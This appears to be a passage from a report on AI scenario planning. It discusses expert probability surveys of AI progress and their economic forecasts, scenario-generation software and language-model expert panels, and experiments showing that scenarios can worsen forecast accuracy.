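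Hobbs and colleagues call all four classes plausible because the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. Progress could stall if larger training runs stop yielding gains and if training in step-by-step reasoning helps little outside mathematics and coding. But developers will probably find at least some improvements by 2030. The case for continued progress rests partly on estimates that training runs in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Progress could accelerate if AI systems speed up AI research, but the paper cites trials of coding assistants with conflicting results. Developers finished tasks 26% faster in one set of trials, while experienced developers took about 20% longer in another trial.

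Each class also has a historical precedent. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept improving at a steady rate for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster. These examples make each path easier to imagine, but a planner can't infer from them how often technologies follow it.

The OECD team also interviewed nine technical experts. Their expectations for 2030 mostly matched "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The interviews suggest that these middle two classes are more likely than the outer two, but the paper gives no probabilities. A class with a 3% chance and one with a 40% chance would both count as plausible if the evidence couldn't rule them out.

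### Three scenarios with probabilities

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for probabilities. Their working paper comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, and several partners, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It has three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030:

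| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs semi-autonomous laboratories that make rapid advances, for instance in solar cells | Reduces years of research to months or days |
| Software | Handles half of the freelance jobs that would take an experienced person a day | Handles almost all freelance jobs that would take five days | Surpasses every freelance software engineer |
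| Acting for people | Tops up an online grocery basket | Manages complex business roles | Runs a business as well as a competent chief executive |
| The physical world | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can | Robots can help in any home or factory |

A capability counts only if an AI system can do the task as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay the system's use. AI could therefore progress rapidly and still have low adoption.

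The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took about eight hours on average. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject. To partly correct for this, they reweighted the economists' responses by experience and location.

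On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, with 45% for slow and 13% for rapid, while the public gave 41% for slow and 18% for rapid. Individual forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%.

### What the 14% refers to

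The survey asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, which of the three scenarios best matches the world. The 14% is therefore the economists' average probability that the panel would choose "rapid", not that everything in the rapid description comes true.

Suppose AI systems in 2030 surpass every freelance programmer and do years of research in weeks, but robots can manage only simple chores. The rapid scenario would be false as written, yet the panel might still choose it as the closest match. The panel would presumably also choose it if the full description came true, so the chance of the full description coming true can't be more than 14%. But the chance that part of it comes true could be much higher, so a ministry interested only in software jobs can't use 14% as its estimate.

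The slow scenario is similarly broad. If progress had stopped in early 2026, AI systems might never have reached even the level it describes, but the panel would still have had to choose that scenario. The 39% therefore includes outcomes that the OECD would place in "Progress Stalls".

The same objection applies to FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys, because its members also chose the best-matching scenario. According to Karger and colleagues, LEAP respondents in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents in the economic study did. This suggests that the LEAP respondents expected faster progress overall, though they may not have expected every capability on the list.

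Karger and colleagues say they meant the scenarios as broad benchmarks. They told respondents that progress could be fast in some areas and slow in others, and asked for the best match on balance. This is a good way to ask about the general pace of progress, because three detailed descriptions taken literally would leave out most possible worlds, and their probabilities would not add up to 100%. The public summary, a Forecasting Research Institute post with the same title as the paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is worded less carefully. It explains that the probabilities are for the scenario that "most closely" matches the world, but it also refers to a 14% chance of the rapid scenario "materializing".

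### Forecasts with and without a scenario

Respondents also forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They first gave *unconditional* forecasts, which reflect everything they believe, including how fast they expect AI to improve, and then *conditional* forecasts, which assume each scenario in turn. The table gives the median forecasts for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years before each date, and for the labour force participation rate, which is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. This rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

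| | Growth to 2030: unconditional / rapid | Growth to 2050: unconditional / rapid | Participation in 2030: unconditional / rapid | Participation in 2050: unconditional / rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
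| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The economists' median for growth to 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. For participation in the slow scenario, it was 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050. (The paper's text gives 59.3% for the rapid scenario in 2030, slightly more than the 59.1% in its chart.)

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast was similar to rates the United States had after the Second World War. Many of them expected firms to take a long time to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Growing one percentage point faster would still make the American economy larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario compared with $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. The economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their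 median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in the late 2040s were 1% and 7%.

A gap between two conditional forecasts may not be entirely due to AI. Forecast labour force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which Karger and colleagues convert into roughly 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the two scenarios probably differ in ways other than the pace of AI progress. For example, a long recession could slow AI research by cutting investment and also push people out of the labour force. This would lower participation in the slow scenario for reasons that have little to do with AI, so the comparison would understate AI's effect.

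### Combining conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts and scenario probabilities together give an overall distribution. To find the chance that growth is below some value x, a forecaster works out that chance within each scenario, multiplies it by the scenario's probability and adds up the results:

F(x) = p₁F₁(x) + p₂F₂(x) + p₃F₃(x)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three scenarios, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the chances that growth is below x in each scenario.

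Take the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. They gave only medians for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the calculation needs an assumption about the spread. Suppose growth has a normal distribution in each scenario, with a standard deviation of 1 point in the slow and moderate ones. In the rapid scenario, a standard deviation of 1.7 points roughly fits the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.2% and 5.5%. The chance of growth above 4% is then:

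| Scenario | Probability | Median growth | Chance of growth above 4% in this scenario | Contribution to the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.9 points |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 8.1% | 3.8 points |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 34.0% | 4.8 points |
| All three | 100% | 2.4% | – | 9.5% |

The same method gives a 10% chance of growth below 1%. The economists' unconditional 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 4.0%, so the assumed spreads are about right. The rapid scenario accounts for half of the chance of growth above 4%, although its probability is only 14%. If a planner dropped it as too unlikely and rescaled the other two, the estimated chance of growth that fast would fall from 9.5% to 5.5%.

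Averaging the means of the three scenarios, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, gives the exact overall mean, but averaging the medians this way may not give the overall median. For growth, the weighted average of the medians is 2.5%, close to the combined median of 2.4%, because the three distributions overlap a lot and are symmetrical. The method is less accurate for another of the survey's questions, the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The economists' medians were 8.0% in the slow scenario, 12.9% in the moderate one and 24.2% in the rapid one. The weighted average of these is 12.6%, but the economists' unconditional median was 10.1%.

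To see why averaging fails, suppose each scenario led to exactly its median. The slow scenario would account for the lowest 38.6% of the probability, and the moderate one would bring the total to 86%, so the overall median would be 12.9%. If the economists then raised their rapid forecast from 24.2% to 60%, the average of the medians would jump from 12.6% to 17.6%. The overall median would still be 12.9%, because the rapid scenario was already above it. (Part of the gap in the real data may have another cause, since the median economist on one question need not be the median economist on the next.)

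The economists who consider rapid progress likely may also expect it to have larger effects, which complicates combining the group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to each person's answers before combining them. In the pooled forecast for the rapid scenario, the forecast of someone who gives that scenario 30% has three times the weight of the forecast of someone who gives it 10%, other things being equal.

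This step also reveals inconsistent answers. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 30% probability and her forecast under it has a standard deviation of 3 points, but her unconditional forecast has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. The rapid scenario alone contributes at least 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 to the unconditional variance, which is only 1.5² = 2.25. The other scenarios would have to contribute a negative amount, which is impossible. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions failed in this way, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Some of these economists may have held consistent views that the fitted curves described badly.

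### Disagreement about AI and about economics

The individual distributions also help scenario authors decide whether to vary the pace of AI progress or its economic effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

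| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

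By this measure, the economists disagree far more about how a given level of AI would affect the economy than about which level to expect. More importantly, each economist is so uncertain that about 95% of the variance in growth to 2030 would remain even if they knew which scenario would come true.

One weakness of the calculation is that it separates rapid progress from the other two scenarios but combines slow and moderate. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economics, and this is where the economists' probabilities differ most. The effect on growth seems small. The upper and lower quartiles of the probabilities for the slow scenario are 43 percentage points apart, and median growth differs by 0.6 points between slow and moderate, so this disagreement accounts for about a quarter of a point of growth. By comparison, when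 economists all assume moderate progress, the quartiles of their growth forecasts are 0.8 points apart.

The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists could agree that progress until then will be moderate but expect quite different AI systems in 2045. That difference would appear in the table as disagreement about economics. This could explain part of the 39.7% for participation in 2050, compared with 11.6% in 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different capabilities for the same scenario. They think this mattered little because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

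Three paces of AI progress account for only a small part of the economists' uncertainty, which is a reason for a scenario team to use more than one driver. A labour ministry, for example, would learn more by adding a pair of statements about adoption or about how many new jobs appear.

### Whether to publish probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. But forecasters can use numbers to express low confidence. For example, a minister can see from the wide spread of the economists' answers that it would be unwise to rely on any one figure.

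The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations don't publish probabilities either, and the way they built their scenario sets gives them a better reason not to. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of its five scenarios, so the probability that any one of them comes true as written is close to zero, and the five probabilities would not add up to 100%. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for their relevance to policymakers, so the number and variety of its scenarios are weak evidence of how likely each kind of future is.

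FRI's best-match question would avoid part of this problem, since some scenario is always the closest. It works reasonably well when the scenarios differ mainly in pace, but when they differ on six drivers, two judges could agree on every fact about 2030 and still choose different scenarios because one cares more about security and the other about jobs.

Probabilities can also make a set of scenarios less useful for preparation. An official who sees 14% next to a scenario may skip it, even if it would do the most damage. But without probabilities, readers may assume that all the scenarios are equally likely.

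Suppose a retraining scheme costs $1 billion now and would save $5 billion if progress is rapid, but nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of rapid progress is above 20%. A reader who gives three scenarios equal weight would therefore approve it, while one who uses the economists' average of 14% would not. About a quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario 20% or more, so the decision is closer than it looks from the average. Without probabilities, the ministry could still look for a plan that works tolerably in every scenario, but it could not decide how much to spend on a plan that helps in only one.

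A set of scenarios without probabilities can't be scored as a forecast. The OECD's four classes, like Shell's oil scenarios, cover such a wide range that almost any outcome will resemble one of them. The economists gave probabilities, so their error can be measured, for example with the *Brier score*. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting the scenario that occurs as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better.

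| Panel's choice in 2030 | Economists' score | Score for one-third each |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Rapid | 1.11 | 0.67 |

If the panel chooses "rapid", the economists will have done much worse than someone who gave each scenario the same chance. One result would not prove their judgement poor, because events with a 14% chance sometimes happen. But researchers could combine it with scores on other questions and compare the economists with the superforecasters.

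A team can assign probabilities to the pace of progress and also write detailed storylines without probabilities, but it should not apply the pace probabilities to the storylines. In the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" scenario, AI surpasses experts, as it does under rapid progress, but security and international cooperation are also poor. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, security is poor in half of those cases, and cooperation is poor in half of the cases with poor security, the combination has a 3.5% chance.

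## Building scenarios with language models and planning software

Detailed storylines take a lot of work, with or without probabilities. A team with 15 drivers and three outcomes for each would need 1,890 scores just to fill in a cross-impact matrix. Software can do much of this work. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can propose drivers, write high and low statements, estimate influences and draft stories. *Planning software*, which finds sequences of actions that follow a set of rules, can search far more chains of events than people could discuss in a workshop.

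In the simplest arrangement, the software only writes the text. *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2023) examined how useful ChatGPT's scenarios were. In *Key learnings from an AI based approach for scenario narratives*, a cross-impact analysis produces five consistent scenarios for Europe in 2050, and AI then writes the storylines.

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues let managers at a Swedish energy and waste company choose the assumptions for their scenarios. The choices covered seven themes about recycling, each with two or three opposed statements, which allows 288 combinations. Two groups each picked one statement per theme, and ChatGPT turned their picks into stories while the groups listened to a presentation. Both groups chose more reuse, widespread digital tracking, as much recycling as possible and more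 complex products, so their scenarios differed on only three of the seven themes. Comparing the two lists of picks would have shown this before ChatGPT wrote anything.

### How Polyscene searches for stories

Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, starts from events instead of outcomes. The analyst lists the actors and what each wants, and the possible events and the conditions for each. She also describes the starting situation, the drivers, the organisation's concerns and the ending it expects. Finally, she sets a budget, which in the published examples is the maximum number of events in a story.

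A simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios shows how the search works. It has five possible events: a war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the American economy grows. The resupply requires a war, the embargo requires a resupply and a united cartel, and growth requires a divided cartel. The drivers are whether the cartel is united and whether there is a war. With at most three events per sequence, these rules allow 14 sequences, including the one with no events.

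Polyscene then tests the 14 sequences. Every action must serve the actor's goals, respond to another actor or prepare a later action that does either. The events must form one connected story, at least one of the organisation's concerns must change, and the drivers must not all end as the organisation expects. Twelve sequences fail. For example, "war, split, growth" fails because nothing follows from the war. The two that pass are "war, resupply, embargo" and "split, growth". If several stories had ended with the same driver outcomes, Polyscene would have kept only one.

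The rule about expected endings excludes business as usual from every set. This is reasonable for a team that already has a plan for it, but it would be a serious flaw in a forecast, because the expected outcome is often the most likely one.

### Five wars in the set and three in the world

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These countries form 15 pairs, and each pair is a driver that can end at war or at peace. The program took the starting relations on 1 January 2021 mainly from a database of news reports. With a limit of five events, it returned eight endings, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Those five included all three wars that broke out among the six countries by 1 January 2026.

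| Pair | Relations at the start of 2021 | At war in the set | At war by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | Hostile | Yes | No |
| Russia–Ukraine | Tense | Yes | Yes |
| Russia–United States | Tense | Yes | No |
| Russia–Israel | Tense | No | No |
| China–United States | Tense | No | No |
| The other eight pairs | Neutral | No | No |

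Three of the five wars in the set happened, and none of the ten pairs that the set left at peace fought. Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only 2.2% of the time. However, the news data had already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and five picked at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. Much of the success therefore came from the starting relations rather than from the program's search for stories.

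The endings also look less accurate as complete descriptions of who was at war. Only one of the eight, in which the only war is between Russia and Ukraine, matched the world at any point. That war was still going on when Iran fought Israel and the United States, and none of the eight endings combines it with another war. With a budget of seven events, there are three more endings with two wars each, but all three wars were under way at once in June 2025.

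The storylines deserve even less weight. In the story that leads to the Russia–Ukraine war, Ukraine asks Iran for support, although the starting relations list the two as hostile. Polyscene keeps the first sequence it finds for each ending, which isn't necessarily the most believable one.

### What the authors knew in 2026

Abdelwahed and colleagues set their news thresholds using weeks from 2020, and the economic figures also predate the test period. But they chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and five of their six countries fought in at least one of the three wars. An analyst in January 2021 might have chosen other countries, and the result doesn't account for the wars she would have missed by doing so.

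The definition of war also matters. The program counts a pair as already at war only if news reports show at least 280 uses of force in each direction within a week. When checking the results, the researchers counted any exchange of strikes on the other side's forces or territory as war, even one lasting two days. Under a stricter definition, the fighting between Iran and the United States from 22 to 24 June 2025 might not have counted.

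The choice of budget matters less, because four events would have produced the same five pairs. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. For a real test, they could publish the sets for many groups of countries now, with a fixed definition of war, and count the hits and misses in 2031.

### Shipping routes and the missing factory stops

The other case study covers the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz over the same five years. Its three drivers are whether the route is closed, whether ships have diverted, and whether a manufacturer or refiner that depends on the route has stopped production. The three endings in each set are that the route is closed, that ships have diverted, or both.

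The diversion ending came true at Suez when container ships began to avoid the Red Sea in December 2023. The *Ever Given* had also blocked the canal in March 2021, while some ships took the longer route around Africa. The researchers don't count that incident as a success because they had used it to set a threshold. One ending also came true at Baltimore, after a ship destroyed a bridge in 2024, and another at Panama, where drought led the shipping company Maersk to move some cargo by rail. Eight of the 12 endings across the four routes never occurred.

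These successes are weak evidence because the sets could not have missed a closure or a diversion. If no factory stops, closure and diversion can combine in only three ways besides business as usual, and every set contains all three. The only possibility the sets excluded, a production stop, happened in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because the diversions had delayed parts and materials.

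Polyscene missed the stops because each late delivery uses up one event, however long the delay lasts. A stop takes six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock), but the budget was five. The researchers suggest that Polyscene could reach a stop with a larger budget, but their runs with seven events still found only three endings. A single event that covers a month of late deliveries might have helped more.

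The causes were often wrong too. In the Suez story, ships divert because of a blockage, while in reality they were avoiding attacks. The difference matters to planners because warships can protect ships from attackers but can't clear a canal. In the Panama story, ships go around South America because the model has no railway.

A team using Polyscene for AI would face the same limitation. The researchers in the war study took their 65 event types from an existing classification of international relations, but a team studying AI would have to write its own list, perhaps with model releases, accidents, new laws and export bans. If nobody thought to include a new training method, it could never appear in a story.

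### Ranking stories by likelihood

An older system, the IBM Scenario Planning Advisor, does consider how likely events are. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, analysts describe causes and effects and estimate their likelihoods. The software gives likelier events smaller penalties, then finds many chains of events that have low total penalties and explain the risks the analysts have observed. It then groups similar chains into scenarios.

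Suppose a team wants to explain why few firms use AI in 2030. In one chain of events, AI errors cause large losses (50%) and insurers then refuse to cover AI (40%), which gives a 20% chance. In another, the same losses lead insurers to raise their prices instead (30%), which gives a 15% chance. In a third, a court bans automated decisions (4%). A system that kept only the two most likely chains would return two stories about insurers. Polyscene would also keep the court ban if one of the drivers was whether the law allows automated decisions.

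The IBM approach helps a team that has time to prepare for only a few futures, provided its estimates are reasonable. Polyscene doesn't favor familiar futures as the IBM approach does, but its budget also affects which futures appear. A budget of five events can include a single very unlikely event but not a likely sequence of eight ordinary ones. The factory stops at Suez involved this kind of sequence of ordinary events.

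### One language model as a whole panel

Ross and Ross also automate the judgements that Polyscene leaves to an analyst. Their subject is Germany's energy transition up to 2050. One language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international situation. The work has four stages:

1. The simulated experts choose 15 drivers, such as the strictness of climate policy, and define three outcomes for each. This gives about 14 million combinations. They also fill in the 1,890 influence scores and record their confidence in each one.
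2. A conventional program uses the scores to simulate 10,000 histories in five-year steps, with random disturbances along the way.
3. The language model plays ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and consumers, who compare four of the histories and choose one.
4. The model plays three modelling specialists who turn the chosen history into numbers, such as a carbon price for each period.

The instructions tell the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they must settle on one answer each time. Ross and Ross say the process takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing to repeat. They have published the transcripts, so anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score, although reading all of the more than 250,000 words would take about 17 hours.

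The random disturbances show which scenarios remain when the scores change slightly, and the simulated specialists checked whether their own numbers were plausible. Ross and Ross don't report a comparison with human experts, another language model or real events. They describe the German case as a proof of concept. It shows that the process can run from start to finish without human help, but provides little evidence that the scores are right. As a modest first check, real energy experts could score 50 randomly chosen cells without seeing the model's answers.

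### When simulated experts share a mistake

Adding experts to a panel normally helps because their errors partly cancel out. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. Five experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, which is possible if one model plays them all, they are worth only 1.1. Ross and Ross don't estimate this correlation.

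Random changes to the scores can't reveal a mistake that runs through the whole matrix. Each outcome's total is the sum of 14 scores, one from each of the other drivers. If each score is half a point too high or too low at random, the total is typically off by about 1.9. But if the model overrates everything that favours net zero by half a point, the total for net zero is off by 7. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the different experts. Using different models would probably help, but models trained on much of the same text may still share some errors.

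*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses simulated experts to explore the future of generative AI. Its stated limitations include built-in biases, sensitivity to starting conditions, and the date at which a model's knowledge stops. This cutoff is a particular problem for AI scenarios because figures on AI go out of date so quickly. A panel that starts from outdated figures could score every influence sensibly and still place its low statement below the current level.

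### Familiar futures and smooth stories

Language models learn from existing text, so they may favour futures that people have already written about. The wording of a prompt can add to this bias. Ross and Ross told their simulated stakeholders to prefer histories that reach net zero by 2050, and to choose one with high emissions only if they could justify an exception. An earlier screening step removed sudden jumps and reversals that lacked a convincing explanation. Such rules might suit a team looking for one policy pathway, but they could remove the surprises that a team preparing for AI most needs to consider.

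Models may also lean towards optimism. *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, a scholar's commentary from How is AI Changing Science, concedes that the models' optimism about helping the social sciences might seem uncritical and naive. This is one person's impression, so a team should check the tone of its own results before correcting for optimism.

Well-written text can also hide contradictions. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nisha Simon titled *Large language models are incoherent storytellers*. Newer models may do better, but the German example still contains tensions. In the history the stakeholders chose, climate policy and carbon prices tighten only in 2045, the year by which Germany aims to reach net zero. Public acceptance then falls in the final period. The screening was supposed to catch such late rushes and reversals unless they had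 a credible explanation. Ross and Ross recommend checking the storyline before using it to support a decision.

### An illustrative procedure for AI scenarios

The following illustrative procedure combines published techniques but has not itself been published or tested. It resembles Persson and colleagues' workshop, except that a language model proposes the statements and people review them. In this invented example, a ministry wants scenarios for how AI will change office work in the UK by December 2030.

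1. Give the model a dated page of facts about AI adoption, prices and performance. In ten separate sessions, ask which factors could change the answer. Save the prompts, the answers and the version of the model.
2. Request a high statement for each factor in one session and a low statement in another. Ask for a surprising outcome and the events that could cause it.
3. Remove duplicates. If nobody can describe a world in which one factor is high and another is low, or the reverse, treat them as the same factor.
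4. Group causes with their effects, choose the most important and uncertain groups as drivers, and edit each pair so that both statements measure the same thing.
5. Check which outcomes can occur together, and record a reason for every combination removed.
6. Use a program to choose a small set that spreads the drivers as widely as possible.
7. Have the model write a dated storyline for each scenario.

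The separate requests are meant to stop the model from writing the low statement by adding "not" to the high one. Suppose the high statement is "Most large firms let AI approve invoices without human review." A model that hasn't seen it has to come up with its own low scenario, perhaps one in which insurers require an employee to sign off on every payment and firms hire thousands of reviewers. The disadvantage is that the two statements may measure different things, so someone has to edit them in step 4.

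The team should not choose drivers by counting how often the model suggests them. A driver that appears in all ten sessions may just be common in the training data. A driver that appears only once could be nonsense or the most useful idea on the list, so a person should look at it before deleting it.

Suppose the team ends up with four drivers: how much office work AI can do reliably, how much of it firms leave unsupervised, the price of AI, and how strictly the law makes firms pay for its mistakes. There are 16 combinations. The team decides that firms won't leave AI unsupervised if it can do little reliably, which removes four. The remaining 12 combinations could form 792 sets of five, few enough for a short program to test them all. One of the best is:

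| | Capability | Unsupervised use | Price | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Light |
| 2 | Low | Low | High | Strict |
| 3 | High | High | Low | Strict |
| 4 | High | High | High | Light |
| 5 | High | Low | Low | Strict |

This set shows every pair of outcomes except the one the team ruled out. It also includes capable AI that firms supervise closely. The team could change the price and liability in scenario 5 without losing any pairs, so it can choose the outcomes that make the story more useful.

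To check the drafts, the team could remove the titles and have a model that didn't write the story infer the four outcomes and list the events by date. If the model infers little supervision from scenario 5, the story has drifted from its assumptions. A person should still read every draft, because two models can miss the same contradiction. The team should ask for any probabilities separately. Prompts that have a model imagine scenarios before it forecasts, like those in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), need their own accuracy tests.

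Finally, the team can repeat the first four steps with another model. If the second run replaces liability with public trust, for example, the choice of driver depended on the model, and the team can ask people who run offices which of the two matters more.

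## Experiments on whether scenarios improve forecasts

Working with scenarios may improve people's forecasts, widen their ranges, raise their confidence or change their decisions, and one of these can get better while another gets worse. Suppose a forecaster expects 60% of firms to use AI in 2030, with an 80% range of 55% to 65%. After reading a set of scenarios, she keeps her central forecast but widens the range to 40% to 80%. If the share is 75%, her new range contains it, but her central forecast is no more accurate than before. She may also feel surer of the 60% because she can now explain it better. If she funds the same training scheme she would have funded anyway, the exercise has made no practical difference.

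Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. An 80% range should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, so a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain it only half the time should widen them. Researchers need many forecasts with known outcomes to check this, and the outcomes for AI in 2050 aren't known yet. The experiments below therefore either use short-term questions or measure something other than accuracy.

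Few experiments have tested whether scenarios improve forecasts. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report that an extensive literature search found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

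### Ranges and confidence

The earlier of these two, Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), tested how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges. MBA students chose strategic issues and forecast related figures, such as a profit margin or a market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. This looks like an improvement, because people usually give ranges that are too narrow. But the experiment had no control group, so some of the widening might have come from thinking about the same question twice.

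In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none about how a quantity such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population might change. They then forecast that quantity over the next fifty years. People who read any kind of scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one, although scenario planners add a contrasting story partly to remind people how uncertain the future is.

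Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only one experiment had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew their subjects better. The two experiments also reported different measures. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence from *subjective uncertainty*, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect subjective uncertainty. Someone who has read two conflicting stories could therefore give a wider range and still report more confidence, perhaps because she feels better informed. A team that wants to know how its scenarios changed its uncertainty can ask for 10th and 90th percentiles before and after, rather than asking people how confident they are, since reported confidence may rise even as the range widens.

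The fifty-year horizon makes this experiment unusually relevant to long-range AI forecasts. But we can't yet know whether the scenarios made the participants' forecasts more accurate, because the last of those forecasts can't be checked until the mid-2040s. The participants could also use long records of murder rates and population growth, while AI forecasters have no record of past transitions to AGI.

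The literature review in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes two other experiments in which scenarios also raised confidence. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios along with past sales figures. The scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. In 2013, Önkal and co-authors found a similar rise in confidence when people forecast ranges instead of single values. Workshop participants' reports of feeling more confident afterwards are therefore little evidence that their forecasts are better.

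### Two stories about one product

Goodwin and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which measured accuracy, confidence and decisions. They asked 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets. Each student saw a graph of each product's demand over the previous 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant level of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read stronger versions of both.

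| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Implied standard deviation, steadier products (true value 12.5) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Implied standard deviation, more variable products (true value 25) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected sales from the production plan, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The students who read scenarios made errors about 40% larger than the others. (Ordinary forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 units.)

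The scenarios didn't make students more aware of how much demand could vary, either. Each student gave the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers converted this into a standard deviation. For example, a student who forecast 140 units and was 80% sure that demand would be between 133 and 147 implied a standard deviation of about 5.5. The average was near 5 in all three groups, for both steadier and more variable products. With a standard deviation of 5, 80% ranges centered on the correct forecast of 125 would have contained demand only about 40% of the time for the steadier products and 20% for the more variable ones.

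Students also had to divide 750 units of production among the six products. Making 125 of each would have given the highest expected sales, 696 units. The group without scenarios came closest to this, and its plans also had a better average chance of meeting demand in full. When the researchers recalculated the plans using the software's forecasts and the full production capacity, the three groups no longer differed significantly. This suggests that the scenarios made the plans worse mainly by making the forecasts worse.

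Scenarios seem to have made the forecasts worse because of how students combined the stories with the graphs. Even without scenarios, students gave too much weight to the most recent week. For a product with steadier demand, their forecasts were about 1.1 units higher for each unit by which the latest demand exceeded the average, compared with about 1.5 units higher when they had scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to the story that agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other one.

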